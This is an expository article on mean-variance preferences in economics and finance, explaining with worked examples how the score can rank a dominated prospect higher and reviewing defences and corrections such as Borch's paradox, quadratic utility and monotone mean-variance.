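# The monotonicity flaw in mean-variance preferences and its corrections

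## Mean-variance preferences and the idea of dominance

A mean-variance preference is a rule that ranks uncertain payoffs by a score, the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance. Investors use the rule to choose portfolios, insurers use it to decide how much risk to pass on, and some designers of learning algorithms use it to discourage erratic results. Economists have long known that a payoff's score can fall when some of its outcomes improve and none get worse, because variance counts deviations above the average as well as below it. Economists and mathematicians have since worked out several corrections. The best known, monotone mean-variance, changes the score as little as possible.

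### States, prospects and the score

The theory starts from a list of states, each describing a way an uncertain matter might turn out, exactly one of which will prove true. A prospect assigns an amount of money to each state. For example, if there are three equally likely states, a prospect f might pay 0 dollars in the first, 3 in the second and 6 in the third. The mean of f, written E[f], is the sum of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, here (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3. The variance, Var[f], is the average squared distance from the mean, here (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.45 dollars.

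The mean-variance score combines the two numbers:

U_θ(f) = E[f] − (θ/2)Var[f]

The constant θ > 0 sets the aversion to variance. With θ = 0.1, the prospect f scores 3 − 0.05 × 6 = 2.70. A sure payment has no variance, so a sure $2.70 has the same score, and the agent is indifferent between the two. The agent would therefore give up as much as 30 cents of f's $3 mean to remove the uncertainty. Since variance is measured in squared dollars, θ is measured in 1/dollars, and 1/θ is an amount of money ($10 here).

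### Where the rule came from

According to Pressacco and Ziani, the mean-variance approach in finance began in 1940, when the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied an insurer that can pass on a share of each policy's risk to a reinsurer. Few economists noticed his work, and Rubinstein (2006), in *Bruno de Finetti and Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, introduced the first English translation more than sixty years later. Harry Markowitz, the American economist usually credited with the method, acknowledged in *De Finetti Scoops Markowitz* that de Finetti had "essentially proposed mean-variance analysis with correlated risks". However, de Finetti had computed the best trade-offs only for uncorrelated risks, and one of his conjectures about the correlated case was wrong.

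Markowitz came to the idea independently, as a doctoral student looking for a way to apply mathematics to the stock market. One afternoon in the library, he was reading a book by John Burr Williams, who valued a stock by its future dividends. Those dividends are uncertain, so Markowitz took Williams to mean their expected value. But, as he recalled in his Nobel autobiography, *Harry M. Markowitz*, an investor who cares only about expected value needs only the one security with the highest expectation. Real investors spread their money to reduce risk, and Markowitz thought of variance as a way to measure that risk.

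In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) rejects the expected-return rule because it never prefers a diversified portfolio to every undiversified one. He replaces it with a rule that treats expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. The gain from diversifying then depends on how returns move together. If two securities have the same variance V and correlation ρ, a portfolio split equally between them has variance V(1 + ρ)/2. This equals V/2 when the returns are uncorrelated and V when they are perfectly correlated. Markowitz accordingly notes that a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size that mixes railways, utilities, mines and manufacturers.

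In 1952, Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other offered at least the same mean with less variance, or a higher mean with no more variance. He left the choice among efficient portfolios to the investor and did not define a single score for making it. An investor can make that choice by maximising the score U_θ. Any portfolio that maximises it is efficient, and a larger θ leads to one with less variance and a lower mean. Markowitz thought his rule suited institutions that want to avoid gambling, and he pointed out that a taste for gambling might depend on a third feature of the distribution, its lopsidedness, which the mean and variance leave out.

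James Tobin's *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (1958) used the same two quantities to explain why people hold cash when bonds pay interest. In his model, an investor divides savings between cash, which earns nothing, and a bond that pays interest r and whose price may rise or fall by the end of the year, with an expected change of zero. Expected return and standard deviation both rise in proportion to the share held in the bond, so a cautious investor may keep some cash. Tobin admitted that describing a whole distribution by two numbers "is a simplification", but defended it for investors whose beliefs fit a two-parameter family, such as the normal distributions, or whose utility function is quadratic. Tobin invited Markowitz to Yale for 1955–56, and Markowitz wrote most of his 1959 book on portfolio selection there.

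### Why it spread

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, put the success of the score down to its "analytical tractability and clear intuitive meaning". One risky asset is enough to show the tractability. Let each dollar in the asset grow to an uncertain amount X by the end of the period, and each dollar in a safe asset to a sure amount R. An investor with one dollar puts a fraction α into the risky asset and ends with wealth R + α(X − R). The score of that wealth is

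R + α(E[X] − R) − (θ/2)α²Var[X]

As α grows, the gain in the mean rises in a straight line while the penalty rises with the square. The score therefore traces an upside-down parabola, and setting its slope to zero gives Markowitz's formula for the best fraction:

α* = (E[X] − R)/(θVar[X])

The investor holds more of the asset when its expected return exceeds the safe return by more, and less when the variance or θ is larger. With several risky assets, the formula has the same form, but a vector of mean excess returns replaces the single excess return and a covariance matrix replaces the variance.

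In a numerical example from Maccheroni and colleagues, a risky asset returns 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03 and 1.05 in five states with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The safe return is 1, and θ is 10. The risky asset has a mean return of 1.01 and a variance of 0.00048, so α* = 0.01/(10 × 0.00048), or about 2.08. The investor borrows about $1.08 for every dollar of their own and puts everything into the risky asset. The calculation uses nothing else about the distribution, so anyone with estimates of the means and covariances can do it.

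Even so, the financial industry took more than twenty years to adopt the method. An account of the adoption from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, mentions the stock market fall of the early 1970s, a new American pension law and the arrival of fast enough computers. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) describes mean-variance as by far the most recognised framework in business decision-making, used for factory investments and company valuations as well as for portfolios. Much of that use is through the capital asset pricing model, a theory of what return a risky asset should earn, which grew out of Markowitz's work. According to *Portfolio Optimization* (Palomar, 2024), the idea is still central, but most portfolio managers either adjust the plain formula with rules of thumb or avoid it.

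### Dominance, monotonicity and cash

One prospect statewise dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some state of positive probability. Ranking the dominant prospect higher requires no judgement about risk. For example, let g pay 0, 3 and 7 in the three equally likely states from before. It pays the same as f in the first two states and a dollar more in the third, so g statewise dominates f.

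First-order stochastic dominance compares the probabilities of payoffs rather than the payoffs in each state. One prospect dominates another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely as the other to pay more than that amount. The dominance is strict if it is also more likely to do so for some threshold. Let h pay 7, 0 and 3. It does not statewise dominate f, because in the second state h pays nothing and f pays 3. But h first-order dominates f, because the two have the same chance of exceeding any threshold below 6 and only h can pay more than 6.

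| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Mean | Variance | Score at θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 2.70 |
| g | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3.33 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| h | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3.33 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| f + 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 4.70 |

Statewise dominance always implies first-order dominance. The reverse holds after reordering the payoffs, at least when the states are equally likely. If h first-order dominates f and the payoffs of each are sorted from lowest to highest, h pays at least as much as f in every position. Reordering payoffs among equally likely states changes neither the mean nor the variance, which is why g and h have the same score. The mean-variance score therefore respects either both kinds of dominance or neither, and statewise dominance is easier to work with.

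A preference is monotone if it never ranks a dominated prospect above the one that dominates it, and strictly monotone if it always ranks the dominated one lower. The difference matters for some of the corrections. An agent who scores prospects only by their worst payoff has a monotone preference, since raising payoffs can never lower the worst one. This preference is not strictly monotone, because the extra dollar in the third state leaves the worst payoff at zero, so f and g get the same score. An agent who scores prospects by their mean has a strictly monotone preference, because an extra dollar in any state of positive probability raises the mean.

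The last property is cash-invariance, which a score has if adding a sure amount c to a prospect raises the score by exactly c. Adding 2 dollars to f in every state gives the payoffs 2, 5 and 8. The mean rises by 2 and the distances from the mean don't change, so the score rises from 2.70 to 4.70. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018) lists "translation invariance" and "cash-additivity" among the property's other names. In the theory of risk measures, cash-invariance often appears with monotonicity. Filipović and Kupper (2006), for example, study functions with both properties.

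Cash invariance lets one read a score as a sum of money. It also makes choices independent of wealth, so an agent ranks f and g the same way whether or not she has a sure thousand dollars besides. If an improvement is the same in every state, U_θ rises by exactly that amount, as dominance requires. U_θ can therefore violate dominance only when the improvement differs across states, because only then can the variance change. Hamel notes that variance on its own is neither monotone nor cash-additive. Subtracting it from the mean gives a cash-additive score, but there is no obvious reason why that score should be monotone.

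### Caution and preferring less to more

An agent can dislike risk and still prefer more money to less. Suppose someone can choose between a sure 40 dollars and a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. Many people take the 40, although the toss is worth 50 on average. The toss has a variance of 2,500 and scores 50 − 1,250θ, so an agent who uses U_θ also takes the 40 when θ exceeds 0.008. This choice is reasonable because neither option dominates the other. The toss pays more on heads and less on tails, so the agent gives up a chance of gain to avoid a chance of ending with nothing.

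If the losing side of the coin is changed to pay 40 as well, the agent chooses between a sure 40 and a toss that pays 100 or 40. The toss cannot leave them worse off, so no degree of caution explains still taking the sure 40, which would mean preferring less to more.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, separates the two attitudes. It assigns a utility to each amount of money and ranks prospects by average utility. Risk aversion, as Johnstone and Lindley define it, means that each extra dollar adds some utility, but less than the dollar before. The square root is one such utility function. It gives the original coin toss an average utility of 5 and the sure 40 about 6.3, so the agent takes the 40. Since the square root keeps rising, the same agent takes the improved toss. Mean-variance preferences don't guarantee this, because variance treats outcomes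 above and below the mean alike. The mean-variance score subtracts both what Zhitlukhin (2018), in *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance*, calls "variance above mean", which is good, and "variance below mean", which is bad.

### The Sharpe ratio

Investors often compare funds with a close relative of the score. The Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966, divides the mean excess return by its standard deviation:

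S = (E[X] − R)/√Var[X]

In the five-state example it is 0.01/0.0219, or about 0.46. Doubling a position with borrowed money doubles both the mean excess return and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same. The score does change with the size of the position, and it has a best size, α*. Putting α* back into the expression for the score gives the highest value the investor can reach:

R + S²/(2θ)

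All mean-variance investors with the same beliefs therefore want the mix of risky assets with the highest Sharpe ratio, and θ determines only how they divide their money between that mix and the safe asset. The Sharpe ratio and the mean-variance score remain linked when the investor can trade repeatedly. *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation*, a paper from 2019, finds that with θ = 1 the highest Sharpe ratio from trading that costs nothing to enter is √(2u), where u is the best mean-variance score.

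This close link suggests that the two measures share their faults, and Zhitlukhin observes that the Sharpe ratio is not monotone, because an investor can sometimes raise it by throwing away part of the return. The square-root agent shows that an investor can be cautious and still respect dominance. Can a rule that penalises spread itself, as the mean-variance score does, also respect dominance?

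## When a larger gain lowers the score

In the three-state example, θ was 0.1 and the prospect with the extra dollar scored higher, as dominance requires. But the extra dollar raised the mean by 0.33 and the variance by 2.22, so it would have lowered the score with any θ above 0.3.

Maccheroni and colleagues give an example with θ = 2 and four equally likely states. Let f now pay 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars, and let g pay 1, 2, 3 and 5. The mean of f is 2.50 and its variance is 1.25. At θ = 2 each unit of variance takes one dollar off the score, so f scores 1.25. The extra dollar in g raises the mean to 2.75 but also raises the variance to 2.1875, so g scores only 0.5625. The agent therefore prefers f. In the 2004 draft of their article, Maccheroni and colleagues mistakenly write that g pays more in every state. It pays more only in the fourth state and the same in the other three, which is enough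 for statewise dominance.

The score of g also makes the agent indifferent between g and a sure 56 cents, although g never pays less than a dollar. Varying only the fourth payoff shows why the score is so low.

| Payoff in state 4 | Mean | Variance | Score at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.50 | −0.50 |
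| 10 | 4.00 | 12.50 | −8.50 |

The score peaks when the fourth payoff is about 2.67 dollars and falls as the payoff rises further. At 6 dollars the score is negative, so the agent would rather have nothing than a prospect that is certain to pay at least a dollar.

### What an extra dollar is worth in each state

To find out when this happens in general, take a prospect f and add a small amount ε to its payoff in one state s, which has probability p. The mean rises by pε. The variance changes by

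2pε(f(s) − E[f]) + p(1 − p)ε²

The first term is negative if the state's payoff is below the mean, because raising a low payoff brings it closer to the others. It is positive if the payoff is already above the mean. Subtracting θ/2 times the whole expression from the rise in the mean gives the change in the score:

pε[1 − θ(f(s) − E[f])] − (θ/2)p(1 − p)ε²

For a small enough ε, the term in ε² hardly matters unless the bracket is zero. The bracket is therefore the marginal value of money in state s, per unit of probability:

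1 − θ(f(s) − E[f])

The same marginal value applies to changes that affect many states at once. If z is the amount added in each state, then

U_θ(f + z) − U_θ(f) = E[(1 − θ(f − E[f]))z] − (θ/2)Var[z]

The formula is exact for changes of any size because the score is quadratic in the payoffs. For the four-state prospect f at θ = 2, the marginal values are as follows.

| State | Payoff of f | Distance from the mean | Marginal value |
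|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | −2 |

The four values average 1 because the score is cash-invariant, so an extra cent in every state raises the score by one cent. An extra cent in the worst state counts for four times as much as it would for an agent who cared only about the mean, which is the kind of caution a penalty on risk should produce. But an extra cent in the best state has a negative value. At the starting rate, the whole extra dollar in g changes the score by 0.25 × (−2) = −0.50, and the variance of the addition subtracts another 0.1875, so the score falls from 1.25 to 0.5625.

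The agent with square-root utility also values an extra dollar less in a good state than in a bad one, but the marginal utility of wealth w, 1/(2√w), never reaches zero. In the mean-variance score, the marginal value of a dollar is 1 at the mean and falls by θ for each dollar above it, so it reaches zero at 1/θ dollars above the mean and is negative beyond that.

### The domain of monotonicity

It follows that no state has a negative marginal value as long as no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1/θ. Maccheroni and colleagues call the set of prospects with this property the domain of monotonicity:

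G_θ = {f : f − E[f] ≤ 1/θ with probability one}

The score respects dominance among these prospects. Suppose f and g both belong to G_θ and g dominates f. One can turn f into g gradually, closing the same fraction of the gap in every state at each moment. Every prospect along the way also belongs to G_θ, because the amount by which its payoff exceeds its mean in each state is a weighted average of the amounts for f and g. Each step adds money only where its marginal value is zero or positive, so the score cannot fall.

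For any payoff outside G_θ, however close, some gain lowers the score. Let A be the set of states in which the payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1/θ. The marginal value is negative in all of these states, so an extra cent in each of them lowers the score. A larger gain there lowers it further, because the variance of the added payoff also reduces the score. Taking a little money away in A raises the score, so the agent would even pay to give up part of the payoff there.

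Suppose an agent starts inside G_θ and the highest payoff is d dollars below the limit. Then any improvement of at most 2d dollars in each state raises the score, because each dollar it adds to the mean is worth at least θd at the starting rates, while the penalty on the improvement's variance is less than θd per dollar added to the mean. A larger improvement may or may not raise the score.

The four-state example shows that g can still score higher than f when g is outside G_θ. The top payoff of f is 1.5 above its mean, so f belongs to G_θ when θ is at most 0.67. The top payoff of g is 2.25 above its mean, so g belongs only when θ is at most 0.44. But g scores lower than f only when θ exceeds 0.53. At θ = 0.5, g is outside G_θ and still scores 2.20, compared with 2.19 for f. At this θ, as the fourth payoff rises from 4 to 5, the score increases until the payoff reaches 4.67 and then falls,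 but by less than it rose.

The condition restricts only how far payoffs rise above the mean, not how far they fall below it. If θ = 0.1, the limit is $10. A 1% chance of losing $500, with no gain or loss otherwise, has a mean of −$5. Its best outcome is only $5 above that, so it belongs to G_θ. A 1% chance of winning $500 has the same variance, but its best outcome is $495 above its mean of $5, so it is outside G_θ.

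A normally distributed payoff has no upper bound, so it lies outside G_θ for every θ above zero, though sometimes it rarely exceeds the limit of 1/θ above its mean. If 1/θ equals three standard deviations, the probability of exceeding it is about 0.1%. Many ordinary portfolios never exceed the limit. In the five-state example with one risky asset, θ is 10, so the limit is 10 cents above the mean per dollar invested. The investor's best portfolio has a mean of about 1.021 and pays at most 1.104, so it stays within the limit by nearly two cents.

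### A free chance of a gain

The plainest case is a prospect that pays x dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise. It costs nothing and cannot lead to a loss. Its mean is px and its variance is p(1 − p)x², so its score is

px − (θ/2)p(1 − p)x²

The gain raises the mean in proportion to x and the penalty in proportion to x². The score therefore rises until x = 1/(θ(1 − p)), then falls, returning to zero at twice that size. Beyond that, the score is negative and the agent prefers receiving nothing. With p = 1/2 and θ = 2, for example, the score is x/2 − x²/4, which peaks at a gain of 1 and is negative for gains above 2.

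The table gives the scores at θ = 0.1 for several chances and sizes of gain.

| Chance p | x = $10 | x = $20 | x = $50 | x = $100 | Score peaks at | Agent refuses above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.002 | −0.74 | −3.95 | $10.10 | $20.20 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.20 | −6.25 | −35.00 | $11.11 | $22.22 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 5.00 | −6.25 | −75.00 | $20 | $40 |
| 90% | 8.55 | 16.20 | 33.75 | 45.00 | $100 | $200 |

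An agent with θ = 0.1 accepts a free coin toss for $20 and values it at $5. The agent turns down the same toss for $50, but would accept it if the prize could be capped at $20. The score peaks at $20, where the gain exceeds the mean by (1 − p)x = 1/θ, which puts the prospect on the edge of G_θ.

The column for $100 shows a second kind of reversal, in which the score falls as a gain of fixed size becomes more likely, even though the change is an improvement by first-order dominance. A 10% chance of $100 scores lower than a 1% chance, and a 50% chance scores lower still. The score falls until the chance reaches 40%, then rises. It is positive only when the chance exceeds 80%, so the agent would refuse a free 79% chance of $100.

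For a gain of x dollars, the agent refuses any chance below 1 − 2/(θx). If the gain is $1,000 and θ = 0.1, the agent refuses any chance below 98%. The threshold approaches 100% as x grows, so the agent will refuse any chance short of certainty if the gain is large enough. With a smaller θ, the same problem occurs at larger gains. At θ = 0.001, the agent accepts the coin toss for $50 or $100 but refuses one for $5,000.

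The agent never refuses a free chance of a gain below 2/θ, however unlikely the gain is. This limit is $20 at θ = 0.1 and $2,000 at θ = 0.001. If all the possible gains are small compared with 1/θ, the flaw does not appear. Because the score is cash-invariant, someone with a sure million dollars and θ = 0.1 also refuses the toss for $50. A rich investor who wants to accept such gambles has to choose a smaller θ.

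### Penalising the standard deviation instead

Since the trouble comes from a penalty that grows with the square of the gain, it might seem better to penalise the standard deviation, which grows only in proportion. The score is then the mean minus k times the standard deviation, for some constant k > 0. A free chance p of a gain x scores

x(p − k√(p(1 − p)))

The size of the gain is now just a multiplier and cannot affect the sign. The score is negative whenever

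p/(1 − p) < k²

The left-hand side is the odds of winning. If the odds are below k², the agent refuses the free chance, whatever the size of the gain. The threshold is a 50% chance of winning when k = 1, 20% when k = 0.5, and 80% when k = 2. With k = 1, she therefore turns down a 49% chance of a million dollars, and also a 49% chance of a cent. An agent with a penalty on variance would accept the chance of a cent unless θ were enormous, because the variance of such a small gain is negligible. But when the odds are above k², the agent with the standard-deviation penalty accepts a free chance of any size, and her score keeps rising with the gain.

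The four-state example also produces a reversal under this penalty. With k = 1, f scores 2.50 − 1.12 = 1.38 and g scores 2.75 − 1.48 = 1.27. This reversal disappears if k is below about 0.69. Under this penalty, the marginal value of money in a state is 1 minus the product of k and the number of standard deviations by which the payoff exceeds the mean. In a state of probability p, that number is at most √((1 − p)/p), a limit that the free chance reaches. So if k² is no greater than p/(1 − p) for the least likely state, the marginal value is never negative and no reversal can occur. With four equally likely states, this means a k of at most about 0.58. The variance penalty has no such safe range, because one can always make the gain larger.

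The safe range for k shrinks as the states become less likely. With a hundred equally likely states, k can be at most about 0.10, and if events can be arbitrarily unlikely, no positive k is safe. According to *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023), neither the variance nor the standard deviation gives a monotone measure at any positive weight.

### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio has no constant θ or k that an investor could lower. *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean–Variance Preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2026) compares two positions that cost nothing to enter and have three equally likely outcomes. Position A pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2, and position B pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. B dominates A, but A has the higher Sharpe ratio.

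| Position | Outcomes | Mean | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.811 |
| B | −0.3, 0.6, 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.122 | 0.802 |
| B after giving away 0.9 at the top | −0.3, 0.6, 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.735 | 0.816 |

As Černý and colleagues point out, an investor with B could give away 0.9 in the best outcome and have a higher ratio than A's. Giving away 0.9 maximizes the ratio. As the top outcome rises from 1.2, the ratio increases until the outcome reaches 1.5, then declines. It falls to 0.802 at 2.4 and approaches 0.707 as the top outcome grows without limit.

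Choosing how much of each position to hold does not remove the problem, because the score at the best size, S²/(2θ), still depends on the Sharpe ratio S. With θ = 1, an investor who can hold any multiple of A can score at most 0.329, by holding about 1.32 units. An investor who can hold any multiple of B, the better opportunity, can score at most 0.321, by holding about 0.71 units.

A small change in a position raises its Sharpe ratio exactly when it raises the score under a standard-deviation penalty, the mean minus k times the standard deviation, with k set to the position's current ratio. An unlikely gain therefore lowers the ratio more readily when the ratio is already high. For a position with a positive mean, extra money in a state lowers the ratio once the payoff there exceeds the mean by more than the variance divided by the mean. For B that limit is 0.9 + 1.26/0.9 = 2.3, and the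 top outcome of 2.4 is just above it.

The flaw appears even when returns are normally distributed. Zhitlukhin takes a normal return with a mean and standard deviation of 1, measured relative to the safe rate, and caps it at 1. The original return has a Sharpe ratio of 1. The cap lowers the mean to 0.60 and the standard deviation to 0.58, so the ratio rises to about 1.03.

Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, adds a rare bonus to a return with a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and so a Sharpe ratio of 0.1. The bonus is an extra 25% with a probability of one in ten thousand. If it is independent of the original return, it lowers the ratio to 0.0994. (Pav gives 0.0995 because his calculation omits a small cross term.) For very large bonuses, Pav's condition for a fall in the ratio reduces to p/(1 − p) < S², where p is the probability of the bonus and S is the original Sharpe ratio. This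 is the rule for the free chance with S in place of k. When S is 0.1, any sufficiently large bonus with a probability below about 1% lowers the ratio.

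## Why the reversal is called incoherent, and how mean-variance is defended

At θ = 2, the agent prefers f, which pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars, to g, which pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. Maccheroni and colleagues say that such an agent violates "one of the most compelling principles of economic rationality". Karl Borch, a Norwegian insurance theorist, kept teaching mean-variance analysis but wrote in 1974 that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Its defenders reply that it is sound for some utility functions or kinds of payoff, or as an approximation.

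### The appeal to dominance

In every state, someone who holds g has at least as much money as they would with f, so g cannot be worse.

This argument assumes that the agent's choice does not affect which state comes true, and that the payoff in a state covers everything the agent cares about there. It does not use probabilities or attitudes to risk. The agent might answer that they care about the spread of the payoffs as well as the amounts, but the spread depends on payoffs in all four states, and the agent will receive only one of them. Johnstone and Lindley write that "there can be no argument against" first-order dominance "from any angle".

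### A sure loss

A trader can use this preference to make the agent lose money. At θ = 2, f scores 0.6875 more than g. By cash invariance, subtracting 0.6875 from f in every state gives it the same score as g. An agent who holds g would therefore pay up to 68.75 cents to exchange it for f, and would accept the exchange if the trader charged 68 cents.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Score at θ = 2 |
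|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before the trade (g) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 0.5625 |
| Agent after the trade (f − 0.68) | 0.32 | 1.32 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 0.5700 |
| Trader's profit | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.68 | |

After the trade, the agent has a higher score but less money in every state. Defending this result requires denying that it is worse to end up at least 68 cents poorer whatever happens, whereas someone might have dismissed the original reversal because it concerned only one dollar in one state. Cash invariance gives the exact price, but any agent who strictly prefers f and whose preferences do not jump when payoffs change slightly would pay some small sum for the exchange.

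The loss can be large. At θ = 0.1, a free ticket that pays $100 or nothing on a coin toss scores −75, so the agent would pay up to $75 to get rid of it. But the trader cannot keep profiting from the same ticket, because the agent would demand at least $75 to take it back. Since the score ranks all prospects in a single order, no series of trades the agent accepts can leave it with the same ticket and less money.

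A set of bets that loses money in every state is called a Dutch book. Johnstone and Lindley trace the rule against accepting one to de Finetti. An investor can give up money in this way even without a trader to take it. In *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean–Variance Portfolio Allocation*, Černý (2019) works out when an investor can set aside a cash flow that is never negative and make the remaining wealth more efficient by the mean-variance standard.

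### Borch's paradox

A different trade-off between mean and variance might seem to avoid the problem. In 1969 Borch argued that none does. Write μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, and suppose that an agent who dislikes variance is indifferent between any prospect with μ₁ and σ₁ and any prospect with μ₂ and σ₂. If the means differ, the prospect with the higher mean must also have the higher standard deviation. Let it be the second, and let m be the extra mean it offers per dollar of extra standard deviation:

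m = (μ₂ − μ₁)/(σ₂ − σ₁)

Borch constructed two bets with exactly these means and standard deviations. Both pay x with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one pays y₁ and the other y₂. As the larger payoff y of such a bet rises from x, the mean and the standard deviation rise together in the fixed ratio √(p/(1 − p)). Borch chose p to make this ratio equal to m, and x so that both bets have the required moments:

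p/(1 − p) = m², x = μ₁ − mσ₁, y₁ = μ₁ + σ₁/m, y₂ = μ₂ + σ₂/m

Since y₂ is greater than y₁, the second bet dominates the first. Johnstone and Lindley give an example with means of 10 and 20 and standard deviations of 15 and 25. Here m is 1, so p is 1/2 and x is −5. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 on the toss of a coin, and ticket B pays 45 or −5. An agent with θ = 0.05 gives both tickets a score of 4.375, although nobody who wants money could be indifferent between them. An agent with a larger θ prefers A.

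Borch's equations also have a second solution. Two bets that pay 13.75 with probability 16/17, and otherwise −50 and 120 respectively, have the same means and standard deviations as A and B. (Johnstone and Lindley print the formula for the payoff of 120 with a wrong sign.)

Borch's construction applies to any rule that uses only the mean and standard deviation. If one pair of values has a higher mean and a higher standard deviation than another, his bets show that a rule that respects dominance must rank the first pair higher. If the first pair has a higher mean and an equal or lower standard deviation, a risk-averse agent already ranks it higher. The rule must therefore rank by mean and use the standard deviation only to break ties. An agent who followed it would risk a fortune to raise the expected gain by a cent.

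Borch concluded that "it is impossible to draw indifference curves" between mean and standard deviation. Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong. Borch showed that nobody can reasonably be indifferent between every prospect with one pair of moments and every prospect with another, but someone may be indifferent between particular ones. For example, suppose two payoffs are normally distributed with the same moments as A and B. The one with the higher mean has a 5.5% chance of losing more than $20, compared with 2.3% for the other, so a cautious person might well find them equally good.

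According to a biography of Borch that Johnstone and Lindley quote, James Tobin had financing for a planned institute that would bring mean-variance analysis into macroeconomic models. He seems to have dropped the project after Borch and the economist Martin Feldstein published their criticisms in 1969. Investors kept using mean-variance analysis anyway. In *The CAPM Debate and the Logic and Philosophy of Finance*, Johnstone calls the argument between mean-variance and expected utility the deepest logical dispute in the history of finance, and regrets that finance students now hardly hear of it.

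### Quadratic utility and the bliss point

David Baron answered Borch in 1977. His reply begins from the fact that an expected utility depends only on the mean and variance, whatever the distribution, if the utility function is quadratic. For a risk-averse agent, one can write it as

u(x) = 2ax − x²

which gives an expected utility of 2aμ − μ² − σ². This utility rises until x = a, the bliss point, and falls beyond it. Baron showed that each pair of bets in Borch's construction includes a payoff beyond the bliss point. In the case of A and B, an agent with quadratic utility is indifferent only if 25 and 45 have the same utility, which puts the bliss point halfway between them, at $35. For this agent, the gain from 25 to 35 exactly offsets the harm from 35 to 45. If no prospect on offer can pay more than $35, ticket B is not on offer and the paradox disappears.

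The restriction has to apply to every payoff. Some textbooks require only that the mean stay below the bliss point, but Johnstone and Lindley show that this is not enough. With a bliss point of $35, a coin toss that pays $45 or −$5 has the same expected utility as one that pays $61 or $3, even though both means are below $35 and the second toss pays more whichever way the coin lands. Johnstone and Lindley add that excluding high payoffs is especially awkward because those prospects may interest an investor most.

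Quadratic utility also implies that people become more cautious as they get richer. Economists measure caution by −u″/u′, the rate at which marginal utility falls relative to its level. For quadratic utility this is 1/(a − x), so with a bliss point a of $35, caution is four times as high at a wealth x of $25 as at −$5.

The score U_θ is not an expected quadratic utility, but the two are closely related. The marginal value of money in state s under U_θ equals θ times

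E[f] + 1/θ − f(s)

For small changes to f, the agent therefore behaves like someone with quadratic utility and a bliss point 1/θ above the mean of f. Baron's condition requires that no payoff exceed the mean by more than 1/θ, which defines the domain of monotonicity G_θ. His defence identifies the prospects for which the rule is sound, but does not justify using it for others.

Having enough money also doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. A person satisfied with $35 would have the same bliss point whichever ticket they held. But at θ = 0.05, the agent's implied bliss point is $30 for ticket A and $40 for ticket B, and a sure million dollars would raise both by a million. Some other mean-variance rules do have a fixed limit. The economists Friedman and Roley found that a broad class of mean-variance utility functions leads to satiation with wealth, much as quadratic utility does.

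### Removing dominated prospects first

In 1969, Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat suggested another way to avoid the reversal. An investor would first discard any prospect that is first-order dominated by another available prospect, then compare the means and variances of the remaining ones. Faced with f and g, the investor would discard f and take g.

This fixes the choice between f and g but makes the agent's choices inconsistent. Suppose θ is still 2 and the agent can also take a sure payment of $1.10, which scores 1.10. Neither f nor the sure payment dominates the other, so the agent takes f, which scores 1.25. Neither g nor the sure payment dominates the other either, because g may pay only a dollar, so the agent takes the sure payment over g, which scores 0.5625. The agent therefore chooses g over f, f over $1.10, and $1.10 over g.

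A trader can now profit repeatedly. Starting with g, the agent pays 9 cents to switch to the sure payment, which leaves $1.01. (At a price of 10 cents or more, g would dominate what is left, and the agent would refuse.) The agent then pays 14 cents to switch to f, and finally accepts g in exchange for f. The agent now holds g again but is 23 cents poorer. By cash invariance, the agent's choices do not depend on the money already lost, so the trader can start over. Discarding dominated options before applying U_θ is therefore worse than applying U_θ alone, which at least ranks prospects in a consistent order.

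### Normal payoffs

Another defence is to restrict the payoffs to normal distributions. The score then never ranks a dominated payoff above the one that dominates it. If two normal payoffs have different standard deviations, neither first-order dominates the other, because the one with the larger standard deviation is more likely to produce both very large gains and very large losses. If their standard deviations are equal, the one with the higher mean dominates and also has the higher score.

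Comparing payoffs state by state gives the same result. If f and g are jointly normal, g − f is normal too. A normal variable with any spread is sometimes negative, so g can pay at least as much as f in every state only if g − f is a constant, and adding a constant to f raises its score by that amount.

For normal payoffs, the score even has a basis in expected utility. An agent with the utility function u(x) = 1 − e^(−θx), which rises forever, gets an expected utility of

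1 − e^(−θμ + θ²σ²/2) = 1 − e^(−θU_θ)

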